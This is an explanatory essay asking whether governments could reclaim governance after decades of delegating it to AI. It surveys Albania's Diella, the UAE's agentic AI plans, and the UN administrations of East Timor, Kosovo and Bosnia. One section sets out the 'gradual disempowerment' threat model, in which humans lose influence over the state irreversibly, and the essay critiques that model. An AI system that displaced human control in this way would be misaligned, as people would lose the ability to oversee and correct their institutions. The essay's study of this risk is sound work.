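# Can human institutions recover after long periods of delegating governance to AI?

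## The problem of taking governance back

Delegating governance means letting someone or something outside an institution make the decisions and do the work that the institution is responsible for. Governments have long done this. A city council hires a firm to run its buses, and a foreign general may sign the laws of a country that has lost a war. A handback is the return of that work, and the authority that goes with it, to the people or institutions that gave it up or had it taken from them.

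Governments can now delegate work to artificial intelligence (AI). Current systems can read a case file, compare it with the rules, draft a decision and carry out the steps that follow, often without a person involved at each one. Suppose that governments left most of their administering, judging and planning to such systems for several decades. The officials who once did the work would have retired, and few people would have trained to replace them. No state has yet delegated nearly this much to AI, so none has tried to take the work back, and the evidence on whether human institutions could do so is indirect. It consists of arguments about what AI would change and the record of institutions that lost control of their own work to other outsiders and later tried to regain it.

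### Government use of AI in late 2026

AI can advise a government, for instance by summarising public opinion for a minister who is free to ignore it. It can draft a contract or a ruling for an official to approve. Or it can make decisions that take effect without anyone's approval. The difference matters if the government later wants to take these tasks back, because an institution that only takes advice still employs people who practise making decisions. The effect of drafting is less clear, because an official who signs hundreds of machine-written texts may eventually lose the ability to say what is wrong with one.

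Romania tried AI in an advisory role in March 2023 with Ion, a system meant to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted, but little came of it. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, by the journalist Kayser-Bril, recounts that the prime minister presented Ion in a live "dialogue" that later turned out to be staged, and that its website stopped responding in early 2025.

Albania's Diella has lasted longer. The government launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services, and Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that September. The title overstates its legal position, because a decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, as Kayser-Bril notes. DW, the German broadcaster, also describes Rama as directly responsible for it. Diella was meant to work on public procurement,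 the buying of goods and services by the state. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, it would help draft terms of reference, specify who may bid, set price limits and check that bidders' documents are complete. The firm says a human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage, so on that description people would still make the decisions.

Even the drafting seems to have come slowly. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Rama still said Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders, and the government had yet to explain fully how oversight would work. The system demonstrably serves the public, but this is useful clerical work, some way from governing. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 the government still called Diella a minister and used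 its avatar to present a procurement reform by video. According to the script, Diella had logged more than 3 million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 electronically sealed documents. A new version lets citizens state a request in ordinary language, then finds the right service and helps prepare the document.

A government that delegates to software also delegates to whoever builds and maintains it. According to the IntelliNews report, Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. Diella's own development is not among those tenders, and the investigation continues.

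The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has set a far larger target. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office announced a plan to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, within two years. In May it reported that the Cabinet had approved a first list of services for the public and businesses, along with a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. By August the project had expanded to strategy and policy work. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) described a workshop for more than 100 federal officials, where the official line was "Human leads, AI enables". *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November the Cabinet approved a national strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries build and run their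 agents. FedAI's partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. The 50% was still a goal when *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) covered the partnerships at the end of that month.

The number of services moved to AI does not measure how many decisions have been handed over. Renewing a permit for someone who plainly qualifies and refusing one to someone who may not both count as "operations", though only the refusal calls for much judgement. Training employees to work with AI agents may not preserve their ability to work without them. Older, simpler software has already shaped or made decisions about welfare claimants in the Netherlands and Australia, where governments later withdrew it. But wholesale delegation that would make a handback difficult is still only planned as of late 2026.

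### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that such delegation would be hard to undo. It describes how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without a sudden takeover, even if every AI system does exactly what its operators ask.

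Voting is the most visible reason states serve their people, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that states cannot run without their citizens. States need taxes to pay for what they do, labour to staff the economy and the administration, and obedience, since even basic functions such as tax collection rest mostly on people complying without force. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a motive to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships need human guards and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

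AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government would get its revenue from their profits and lose a reason to invest in its citizens' skills. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would leave fewer people whose refusal could stop a crackdown. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might become too complex for people to use without AI help. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on taxing its population. The governments of such states tend to be more independent of their citizens.

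States would still have reasons to delegate governance to AI. A government that kept humans in every role might fall behind rivals that did not, and it would pay more for slower administration. Rulers might also expect AI officials to take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Rama has already made the argument about corruption, promising that Diella would make Albanian procurement "100 percent free of corruption", as McCarthy Tétrault quotes him.

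Kulveit and colleagues argue that other parts of society may not correct a state that has drifted away from its people, because influence between systems can do harm as readily as it can help. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Remedies can also shift the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI profits and supports people who no longer earn wages, it eases their economic loss but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the systems that society relies on.

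"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees to which people can lose influence over the state. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, with less crime, better services and rising wealth, but they have less say in how they are governed. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate, how to word it and even what the law currently is. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet basic needs, under a state that acts to preserve itself and treats human involvement as an error or a security risk. Relative disempowerment is milder, but it may make it harder to start returning governance to humans, because citizens with good services have little reason to demand it.

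The claims about taxation, armies and political rights draw on a substantial historical literature, but the claims about AI extend it to a kind of state that has never existed. The comparison with rentier states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil, and it remained one afterwards, which suggests that the institutions a country has before it stops needing its taxpayers affect what happens next. The claim of irreversibility is the boldest and the least supported. It requires several kinds of leverage to fail together, and a state that lets AI draft its regulations but still depends on wage taxes has a strong reason to listen to its citizens. Jedlička has offered a sociological critique of the argument, and other researchers have tried to calculate where a point of no return would lie.

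### When a loss is permanent

The definition of permanent human disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a usable test of whether a loss of control is irreversible. The paper defines it as the permanent loss of both meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. People might still be alive, numerous and prosperous. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not qualify.

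To have influence in this sense, people must be able to use their institutions to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not need to supervise every action or understand every component. A government could therefore hand over a great deal of work without losing influence, provided it could still replace the system or revise its instructions.

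Sienicki and Sienicki separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. They write H_agency(t) for the influence people have at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The other quantity is a conditional probability:

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of influence | F)

Here F is some hazardous process involving AI, such as decades of heavy delegation. H describes a condition at one moment, and Q describes the prospects of avoiding a permanent loss. A country under a caretaker government of AI systems might have a low H but a high Q if it kept trained officials in reserve and a working procedure for dismissing the systems. Q could also fall while H remained high, for example if people still made most decisions but the country had closed its schools of administration. Neither quantity has a calibrated scale, so the notation separates two questions but cannot yet produce a forecast.

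The definition also sets a high bar for evidence. A society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later, so anyone claiming that its disempowerment is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain out of reach. Sienicki and Sienicki are concerned with humanity as a whole, whereas the available precedents involve single countries, cities and organisations, most of which could turn to neighbours, lenders or a higher level of government. A failed handback in one of them would not amount to permanent disempowerment, but it could still show which means of restoration fail, and in what order.

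### What would count as recovery

"Recovery" is too vague a word to compare cases with, so it helps to break it into things that one can observe separately.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes, keeping order and running services. Tax receipts, crime figures and the time a court takes to hear a case give some indication of it. These measures are most informative after an outside administrator's staff and money have gone, because a service that runs well under the administrator may depend on the administrator's capacity rather than the government's.

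Expertise is the knowledge and practised skill, held by people and organisations, that governing requires. It can be measured by counting trained staff and seeing who fills the senior posts, but a better test is whether they can do the job unaided. Expertise may begin to decline before AI takes over any work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make redundant. For example, a student who expects AI to do the work of a tax inspector will probably train for something else.

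Legitimacy means that the people an institution governs accept its right to decide. Surveys, election turnout, and people's willingness to pay taxes and obey rulings that go against them each capture part of it. Because so much of government depends on voluntary compliance, a loss of legitimacy eventually reduces capacity.

A government can have some legitimacy, capacity or expertise without having all three. A new state may have enormous goodwill but almost no trained clerks. Another may collect taxes efficiently through foreign contractors, and so have capacity but lack the expertise to keep it. Delegation to AI could produce a less familiar combination, in which citizens trust the automated service more than the officials who propose to replace it. Those officials would then start with too little legitimacy, even if the constitution said they should decide.

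### Why foreign administrators are the nearest precedent

An external administrator is a foreign, international or appointed authority that governs in place of local institutions. It resembles a governing AI system more closely than ordinary automation does, because it takes over all the work of governing. It makes rules, spends money, appoints officials and settles disputes, sometimes for decades, while local people get little practice at these tasks. When it leaves or gives up part of its power, others have to take over its work, and historians and auditors can examine how well they did.

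The most useful cases are those where an outsider made binding decisions and somebody later returned the power or seriously tried to. It also helps if the cases differ in how long the outsider stayed and whether it trained successors. The United Nations administrations of East Timor and Kosovo meet these conditions. So do Bosnia, where an international official can still impose laws, colonial rule in India and the Congo, and American cities and school districts that their state governments took over. Organisations that withdrew their automated systems, or had to keep working when those systems failed, are also useful. Their technology is closer to AI, but each case involves one office or service rather than a whole government.

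The comparison with administrators has a weakness. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the systems involved in every historical upheaval still relied on people, which gave people some influence and limited how long a regime could fail them. A colonial governor, for example, needed local clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI removes that reliance, as they argue it could, taking governance back from AI would be harder than past handbacks were, and a successful handback is weaker evidence that institutions could recover.

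The record is also hard to interpret because external administrators have hardly ever taken over healthy institutions. The United Nations took charge of East Timor and Kosovo in 1999 after mass violence, Bosnia received its international overseer at the end of a war, colonies came under foreign rule largely through conquest, and American states usually step in when a city is close to bankruptcy or a school district is failing. If such a place is weak ten years after the administrator leaves, the cause may be the administration, the events that led to it, or both. This confounding can also make an administrator look more effective than it was, because a country at the end of a war is near its lowest point and aid money is arriving, so some improvement is likely whoever governs.

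Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing places that began in similar trouble under different arrangements, and by asking what an institution could do before the outsider came. Neither method removes it, since no two wars or bankruptcies are alike. A government that chooses to delegate to AI will also probably start out solvent and at peace, with its records intact and its civil service at work. It would have more to lose than East Timor had in 1999, and many more resources to prepare for taking governance back.

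## East Timor and Kosovo: governments run by the United Nations

The United Nations (UN) took over the government of two territories in 1999. Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. Serbia's campaign against an Albanian insurgency had displaced 460,000 people by late March, and NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Serbia for 78 days until Serbian troops withdrew from Kosovo in June. East Timor, half of an island between Indonesia and Australia, had spent 24 years under Indonesian occupation. That August, 78.5% of its voters chose independence. According to *State-building through neotrusteeship* (Howard, 2013), militias then destroyed about 70% of the territory's infrastructure with the Indonesian military's approval. About 1,500 people died and all state services collapsed.

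The Security Council created the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) in June 1999 and the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) that October. UNTAET governed for about two and a half years, until independence in May 2002. UNMIK governed for almost nine years and still operates in Kosovo. Both territories were small and poor and had popular leaders who wanted independence, so comparing them may show how much recovery depended on how the UN governed and left.

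### What the missions could do

The head of each mission, a Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, could make a law by signing it. Both missions issued almost the same decree, which gave the mission's head all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of the courts. *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* (Lemay-Hebert, 2011) reports that the planners in New York had orders to adapt the Kosovo plan to East Timor, a place they did not know well. Sergio Vieira de Mello, who headed UNTAET, described the job as "benevolent despotism".

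These powers extended to money and appointments. UNMIK made the German mark Kosovo's currency, and European Union (EU) officials wrote its laws on taxation, customs, banking and state spending. UNTAET chose the US dollar for East Timor but supplied no coins. Howard notes that this left the smallest unit too large for most everyday purchases and pushed people towards barter. In East Timor the Special Representative appointed judges on the advice of three Timorese and two foreign experts, and in both territories the Special Representative could overrule any local body. Residents could not vote the missions out. *Kosovo in Limbo* (Chesterman, 2001) found that UNMIK was not accountable to residents in any way, even as it prepared elections for them.

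UNTAET was a single hierarchy that also commanded the peacekeeping troops, and Vieira de Mello led it from start to finish. UNMIK divided the work, with the UN running the civil administration, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) building democratic institutions, and the EU managing the economy. NATO's troops, known as KFOR, never came under UNMIK's command. Nine people headed UNMIK between 1999 and 2013.

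### The institutions already there

UN officials called Kosovo an "empty shell", and the phrase spread to descriptions of East Timor. They had some reason for it, since Hansjörg Strohmeyer, UNTAET's acting chief legal adviser, could not find a single lawyer there when he started work. Aircraft dropped leaflets over the territory asking anyone with legal training to report to the nearest UN or military post.

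But much of East Timor's local administration had survived. Lemay-Hebert reports that a 1999 World Bank assessment estimated that only 20 to 25% of civil servants had left. This seems to contradict Howard, who writes that the former administrators left en masse, though both could be right if those who left had held the senior posts. Village chiefs still settled disputes. By the end of October 1999 the National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), the coalition that had led the independence movement, was holding village elections and appointing representatives at every level. A leaked UNTAET report from the Liquiçá district praised the CNRT as trusted and efficient in managing aid, but recommended that UNTAET take over the work so that people would see who was in charge.

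Kosovo had several competing administrations. In the 1980s and 1990s Serbia's government dismissed more than 100,000 Albanians from their jobs, and from 1991 the Albanians, led by the pacifist Ibrahim Rugova, ran their own schools and clinics in what they called the Republic of Kosova. After the war the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force led by Hashim Thaçi, set up its own administration, while Serbia kept control of services in the north. The UN could not have adopted any one of these administrations without taking sides, but it could have hired more of the people who had kept the Albanian schools and clinics open for eight years. An internal UN document from 2008 still described Kosovo Albanians as lacking expertise in modern government.

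### East Timor's handover

UNTAET began by keeping Timorese leaders out of its decisions. In January 2000 it had 174 professional staff in Dili, the capital, and 17 in the thirteen districts where most people lived. Vieira de Mello set up a council of local leaders, but it could only advise. Xanana Gusmão, who led the CNRT, later said the council's members felt they were there to rubber-stamp UN regulations. In March the head of UNTAET's district office resigned, and thirteen district administrators signed a protest against autocratic decisions. By May José Ramos-Horta, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1996, was asking the Secretary-General to replace every district administrator with a Timorese by August.

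In July 2000 Vieira de Mello formed a cabinet of Timorese and foreign ministers, and a larger council that could propose and amend laws. UNTAET began recruiting thousands of Timorese civil servants and middle managers. International staff now worked under local ministers, which the UN had never tried before. But Vieira de Mello kept the final say, and the Timorese ministers had hardly any staff or money. In December they threatened to resign, comparing themselves to ministers in a banana republic.

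Voters elected a Constituent Assembly in August 2001, and an all-Timorese government took office, but its decisions still needed UN approval. Gusmão won the presidency in April 2002 with 82.7% of the vote. East Timor became independent on 20 May.

By then East Timor's farmers were again growing as much rice and corn as before the violence, and more children were in school. The UN and the World Bank had built or rebuilt five hospitals and 64 health centres. Howard considers the annual budget process and the health system the parts of the new state that the two organisations established best together. The Bank had included Timorese in planning and carrying out its projects from the first assessment, which suggests that early participation helped. The justice system lagged well behind, but it may also be harder to build, since a district can have a working clinic long before it has a competent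 judge.

The courts are the clearest measure of expertise in East Timor. In January 2005 all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations, after more than four years on probation. That left the country with only four qualified judges, all foreign, Lemay-Hebert reports. UNTAET had filled the posts quickly but had not produced people with enough training and experience to take over when it left. Chesterman (2003), in *You, the People*, offers a likely reason. UN missions usually trained local staff by pairing them with foreigners, who might know the job but not how to teach it. Much of the work also took place in English, so trainees mostly watched. UNTAET could not require its recruits to speak Portuguese, Tetum or Indonesian.

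Most Timorese had little to do with the new courts. In a 2003 survey, 84% found village justice easier to understand and 75% found it faster. UNTAET had reason to hesitate to endorse village justice, which appeared to conflict with human rights, particularly women's rights. But village justice continued without UN approval, and the official courts developed largely apart from it.

### The relapse of 2006

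A smaller UN mission stayed until 2005. In May 2006 soldiers whom the government had dismissed took part in riots, and the young army and police force fought each other. By Howard's count, at least 25 people died and about 150,000 fled their homes, in a country of roughly one million. Foreign troops restored order and a new UN mission took over policing, so four years after independence outsiders were again running one of the most basic functions of government.

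At independence the army had looked like a success. An International Organization for Migration programme, funded by the World Bank and the United States, had helped most of the guerrillas who did not join the new force return to civilian life. The force itself seemed largely ready for its main duties of repelling militia raids and helping after natural disasters. Neither duty tested whether soldiers would obey a civilian government during a dispute over their own jobs, so the army could seem ready at handover and still fail in such a dispute.

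The second recovery lasted. East Timor held parliamentary and presidential elections in 2012, and the UN mission left that December. Output had grown by more than 10% a year for five years, though the World Bank attributed this to government spending funded largely by oil. Disputes over land, which UNTAET had left for the new government to resolve, remained a serious problem. The UN has not had to govern any part of East Timor since the mission left. Governments have changed after elections, and in October 2025 the country joined the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

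### Kosovo's handover

The UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) gave local leaders positions before it gave them power. In December 1999 Rugova, Thaçi and a third Kosovo Albanian leader agreed to dissolve their rival administrations by the end of January in return for seats on a joint council. The council's Kosovar members complained that UNMIK made the real decisions without them, even though people took the council for a government. Elected municipal assemblies began to replace this arrangement in October 2000, but UNMIK kept all its discretionary powers over them too.

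The next step was the Constitutional Framework of May 2001, which provided for a parliament, a president and a prime minister. It was supposed to teach Kosovo's parties to compromise. Yet according to Chesterman, none of the local participants accepted the final text, and the head of UNMIK imposed it. UNMIK officials had resisted a reference to the "will of the people" because it would have implied a position on independence. After the election that November, local ministers ran much of the daily business of government, but UNMIK could still annul the parliament's decisions. It declared several resolutions void and rejected attempts to amend the framework in 2003 and 2004.

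In April 2002 UNMIK adopted a policy called "standards before status", which people came to call "Standards to Prevent Status". Kosovo would have to meet benchmarks of good government before anyone discussed whether it could become independent. This resembled an exit condition, a test set in advance that ends the delegation once it is passed, but meeting the standards would only open a discussion. The goals were also vague, and UNMIK and the elected government had no working partnership for reaching them.

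Nineteen people died in riots in March 2004, when Albanian crowds attacked Serbs, other minorities and the international presence. UNMIK then reduced its role. The Secretary-General asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the situation. Eide blamed the "standards before status" policy for political stagnation and urged talks on Kosovo's future. The former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari led those talks and, when the two sides could not agree, recommended independence under international supervision. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008. The EU's rule of law mission, EULEX, took over much of the remaining executive work in police, customs and courts that December, and the office that supervised independence closed in September 2012.

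By yielding mainly to disorder, the UN gave local leaders a reason to organise it. Kosovo's government had spent two years trying to satisfy the standards, but it was the riots that led the UN to reconsider them. UNTAET had also shared more power only after resignations, protests and growing unrest.

Public opinion of UNMIK is unusually well documented because the UN and the US aid agency polled residents regularly. Lemay-Hebert reports that 63.8% of respondents were satisfied with its performance in September and October 2002, but only 20.7% were in the first four months of 2004. By 2009 the figure had recovered to just 23%. These polls measure trust in UNMIK, which may fall while trust in local government rises, or both may fall together. East Timor had no comparable series of polls, so the evidence there is mainly protests and leaders' complaints.

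### Who governs Kosovo in 2026

Kosovo's own politicians, judges and police now do nearly all the governing. The United Nations (2026) describes how demanding this was between September 2025 and March 2026. After the parliamentary election of 28 December, a partial recount found discrepancies affecting more than 50,000 votes. The election commission ordered a full recount, and courts detained 38 people on suspicion of manipulation. When the commission refused to certify the main Serb party, an appeals panel overruled it. The Constitutional Court struck down twelve laws over procedural faults. In March the parliament missed the deadline for electing a president, and the president's attempt to dissolve parliament also went to the Constitutional Court.

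A weak state would probably have handled the fraud and the deadlock worse. Both were serious, but domestic bodies found the fraud and had rules for dealing with the deadlock. Kosovo's courts remain slow, and EULEX and local groups complain that judges detain too many people before trial. Turnout was 45.4%, though this understates participation because the voter lists still contain many people who should no longer be on them.

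Outsiders keep a handful of tasks, some of them important:

- UNMIK certified 2,087 documents in the half-year, such as birth certificates and pension papers. It also relays notices from Interpol, the international police organisation, which Kosovo has been unable to join.
- EULEX monitored around 400 court cases for its latest public report and backs up the Kosovo police if they cannot contain unrest. KFOR is the next line of support.
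- Kosovo's own security force needs the KFOR commander's permission to enter the north. A convoy that drove into North Mitrovica without it in October 2025 had taken a wrong turn, according to the force.
- The Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a separate war crimes court, heard closing statements in February 2026 in the trial of Thaçi, who had by then served as Kosovo's president.

Serbia also still runs schools and hospitals in Kosovo. It announced 400 new jobs in its health institutions there in October 2025 and 350 more vacancies in December.

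Northern Kosovo also had a small handback that winter. Serb officials had walked out of four municipal governments in November 2022, and Albanian-led administrations replaced them. When Serb mayors returned in December 2025, they reported damaged buildings, missing equipment and many recently hired staff who spoke no Serbian. Municipal archives were missing or scattered through the buildings. The transfer was peaceful and the towns had never been without a government, but in three years they still lost some of the records an administration depends on.

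### Divided authority or an imagined void

By 2013, East Timor appeared to be doing better than Kosovo, although Kosovo had more money and better-educated people. The comparison tests a theory by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, who expected international trusteeship to work best under a neighbour or regional organisation with a stake in the outcome, and to fail under the UN. Kosovo had such neighbours in charge, while East Timor was run by the UN. Howard blames Kosovo's poorer results on the division of international authority.

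| Howard's figures | East Timor | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, 2013 | 58.6% | 91.9% |
| Experience of self-rule before 1999 | None | Some |
| Foreign assistance including peacekeeping, 1999–2013 | $5.3 billion | $14.2 billion |
| Output, 2000 | $2.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Output, 2012 | $11.0 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Income per person, 2013 | $5,446 | $3,579 |

The argument is that the way each mission was organised affected the condition of the state. In Kosovo, the UN, the EU, the OSCE and NATO were each in charge of something, and nobody had final authority. Organised crime and corruption grew as a result, and Serbs and Albanians maintained separate institutions. In East Timor a single organisation, UNTAET, was in charge, so it was able to change its approach everywhere at once when it recognised in 2000 that the approach was failing.

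Oil accounts for much of the difference in the output figures, so those figures are poor evidence about institutions. With only two cases, we also cannot separate the effect of undivided authority from that of East Timor's other advantages. Its people were much less divided, and everyone, eventually including Indonesia, accepted that it would become independent. Chesterman considers that agreement decisive. People in East Timor could put up with UN inefficiency because they knew independence would follow, whereas uncertainty over Kosovo's status discouraged investors and kept its politicians from maturing. Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia that the UN ran from 1996 to 1998, fits both explanations, because the UN mission there had a unified military force and a mandate of only thirteen sentences, and it then handed the region back to Croatia.

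Howard replies that ethnic conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because Serb and Albanian criminals in Kosovo work together profitably. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because criminals can work together without agreeing on whether Kosovo is part of Serbia.

Lemay-Hebert argues that the main fault of both missions was that officials saw the territories as empty shells and thought they needed full powers to fill them. They therefore overlooked the people and customs already doing some of the work of governing. When local leaders found they had no real influence inside the system, they opposed it from outside, and the missions lost the consent they needed to govern. Howard's table partly reflects the same assumption. It lists East Timor as having no experience of self-rule, although the CNRT was already running aid distribution in some districts when UNTAET arrived.

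This account explains the loss of trust better than it explains what came later. Both missions shut out local leaders, so exclusion cannot explain why one territory did better than the other. Kosovo's failing economy and undecided status also angered people, as Lemay-Hebert partly concedes. The link to the 2006 crisis is weaker still, because by then Timorese leaders had governed for four years, and they, not the UN, had dismissed the soldiers.

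Chesterman also doubts the remedy. He argues that a UN administration would have been unnecessary if local people could already have controlled the government, and that claiming they "owned" it only made them suspicious. He would have the UN say openly that it holds power, consult people without pretending that they decide, and ensure that any authority it transfers is real. The Timorese cabinet of 2000 supports this view, since its members had titles but few means of doing their jobs. But the World Bank's health and farming projects suggest that real participation was possible much earlier than UNTAET assumed.

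Kosovo has done better since 2013 than Howard's verdict of "failing" suggested. Its courts and election bodies now correct each other, although several international organisations still share the remaining work. Divided authority may have delayed the state in gaining capacity, but it evidently did not prevent it. East Timor started better than Kosovo and has also kept its gains, despite one early relapse.

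The division still affects how the handback ends. Kosovo Online's *Konjufca* reported that in April 2026 Kosovo's foreign minister asked the UN to turn UNMIK into an office that would work on Kosovo's admission to the organisation. Sufaj (2026), in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*, describes the Security Council's debate that October. The United States wanted to close the mission because Kosovo had changed so much since 1999, and Britain asked for a strategic review. France and China wanted the mission to continue, and Russia objected to NATO's plans to adjust its troops. Closing UNMIK would take a new resolution, which any of these five countries could veto however well Kosovo's government performs.

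## Bosnia: thirty years of a foreign official who can impose laws

Bosnia and Herzegovina has lived under a powerful foreign official, the High Representative, for far longer than the United Nations governed East Timor and Kosovo combined. Bosnians elect their own parliaments, run the ministries, collect the taxes and staff the courts, but the High Representative can overrule them or impose a law when they fail to agree on one. Bosnia is therefore a test of whether local institutions learn to settle disputes while an outsider stands ready to do it for them.

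### The office and the Bonn powers

The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war of more than three years between Bosnia's three main peoples: Serbs, Croats and the mostly Muslim Bosniaks. Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) describes the state that Dayton set up as two largely self-governing entities, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. They share a presidency, with one member from each people, and a two-chamber parliament. Each people can block many decisions, which reassured communities that had just been at war but made new laws hard to pass.

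Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement created the High Representative to oversee its civilian side. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of countries and organisations that supervises the settlement, appoints the High Representative through its Steering Board. For two years the office could do little more than coordinate and persuade. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the Council agreed that the High Representative could make binding decisions and dismiss officials who broke their Dayton commitments. These became known as the Bonn powers.

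Carlos Westendorp, a Spanish diplomat, used the powers within days to impose a citizenship law. The office's archive of decisions contains about 30 for 1998 and about 90 for 1999. Paddy Ashdown, a British politician who held the post from 2002 to early 2006, used the powers most, with around 150 decisions in 2002 and again in 2004. He dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials on one day in June 2004. The next High Representatives used the powers much less. Valentin Inzko, an Austrian diplomat, imposed very little in the decade before July 2021, when he banned genocide denial. Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, succeeded Inzko that August and began imposing laws again.

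These totals are a crude measure of intervention. A single decision may impose a whole new law, make a minor amendment or dismiss one mayor. Many of the later decisions lifted bans on people whom earlier High Representatives had dismissed.

### From deadlock to decree: the election rules of 2022

Schmidt's best-known decree concerned the Federation's upper house, the House of Peoples. Cantonal assemblies choose its members, who can block laws and help choose the Federation's president. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court struck down part of the formula for sharing out the seats and told the state parliament to replace it, but the parliament never did. The main Croat party, HDZ BiH, wanted new rules that would strengthen the cantons where most Croats live, and the main Bosniak parties refused.

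After the 2018 election, HDZ BiH would not help form a Federation government until it got its reform, so the government that had taken office in 2015 stayed for another full term without a new mandate. EU and US diplomats mediated talks between the parties, but the talks collapsed in early 2022. On 2 October 2022, shortly after the polls closed in the next election, Schmidt announced the new rules himself. He enlarged the house from 58 seats to 80, changed how the cantons fill its seats, and set deadlines for appointing a government.

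The first decree did not produce a government. In April 2023 a vice-president of the Federation, whose party the new coalition had left out, refused to sign the new government's appointment. Schmidt issued a second decree that suspended the relevant part of the Federation's constitution for a day, and the Federation's first new government in eight years took office.

### Does the power to impose laws prevent compromise?

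Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, then at the European Stability Initiative, a research institute, had described the danger two decades earlier in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003). They compared the High Representative to the British reformers who governed colonial India for what they took to be its own good. Powers meant for emergencies had become a routine way to make laws, and no Bosnian voter, parliament or court could hold the High Representative to account for using them.

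They also argue that the decrees weaken politicians' incentive to compromise. A party leader who compromises with another ethnic group risks losing votes to a more stubborn rival. If a decree will come anyway, the leader can refuse, get the law and blame the High Representative for its unpopular parts. Voters then have little basis for judging the politicians they elected. The resulting deadlock also gives the High Representative another reason to keep the powers, so the arrangement can last even if everyone involved wants it to end.

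A simple inequality makes the bargaining clearer. A party will compromise if

b − c > p × d

where b is what the negotiated law is worth to it, c is what it loses with its own voters by conceding, p is the chance that a decree follows if talks fail, and d is what that decree would be worth. Suppose b is 10 and c is 4, so that compromise is worth 6. With no prospect of a decree, the party compromises. If it expects an equally good law by decree with a probability of 0.8, waiting is worth 8 and it holds out.

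But the result depends on what the decree would contain. If the party expects a decree worth only 5 to it, waiting is worth 4, so it compromises. Ashdown relied on something like this. Under the threat of harsher measures, the state parliament voted for a single system of indirect taxes in 2003 and a single army in 2005, and Bosnian politicians negotiated both laws. The dependence argument is strongest when a party expects the High Representative to give it much of what it wants, as HDZ BiH had reason to expect in 2022.

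Defenders of the powers reply that without them Bosnia would barely have had a state. High Representatives imposed the laws that created a state border service and a state court. They also introduced common car number plates, which let people drive into the other entity without showing where they came from. Parties that wanted the country to split had no reason to build its institutions, whatever they expected the High Representative to do. On this view, removing the powers would more likely have led to stalemate or partition than to compromise.

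Schmidt made a version of this case as he left office. *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), published by the Office of the High Representative, calls the office's work essential because critical reforms remain undone. The office has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion could still be right.

### What the quiet years show

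If the High Representative's decrees were crowding out local agreement, Bosnian politicians should have begun passing more of the difficult laws themselves in the years when he held back. If the decrees were making up for politicians' inability to agree, lawmaking should have stalled in those years.

Bosnian politics mostly stalled as the High Representative's office moved towards restraint. In April 2006, constitutional reforms negotiated by party leaders failed in parliament by two votes. The parties needed more than a year to form a state government after the 2010 election, and again after the 2018 election. Inzko, the High Representative at the time, was imposing almost nothing, so these delays count against the simplest form of the dependence argument.

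This does not refute the argument, because the office never closed. Parties could still hope that a bad enough deadlock would bring a decree, as one did in 2022. Comparing years with many decrees to years with few is also misleading, since High Representatives tend to intervene when parliament is already stuck. A fairer test would compare laws on similar subjects before and after changes in the office that had nothing to do with Bosnian politics, such as the arrival of a more cautious High Representative. It would also have to allow for other outside pressure. In early 2024, for example, the state parliament passed laws on money laundering and conflicts of interest shortly before EU leaders agreed to open membership talks.

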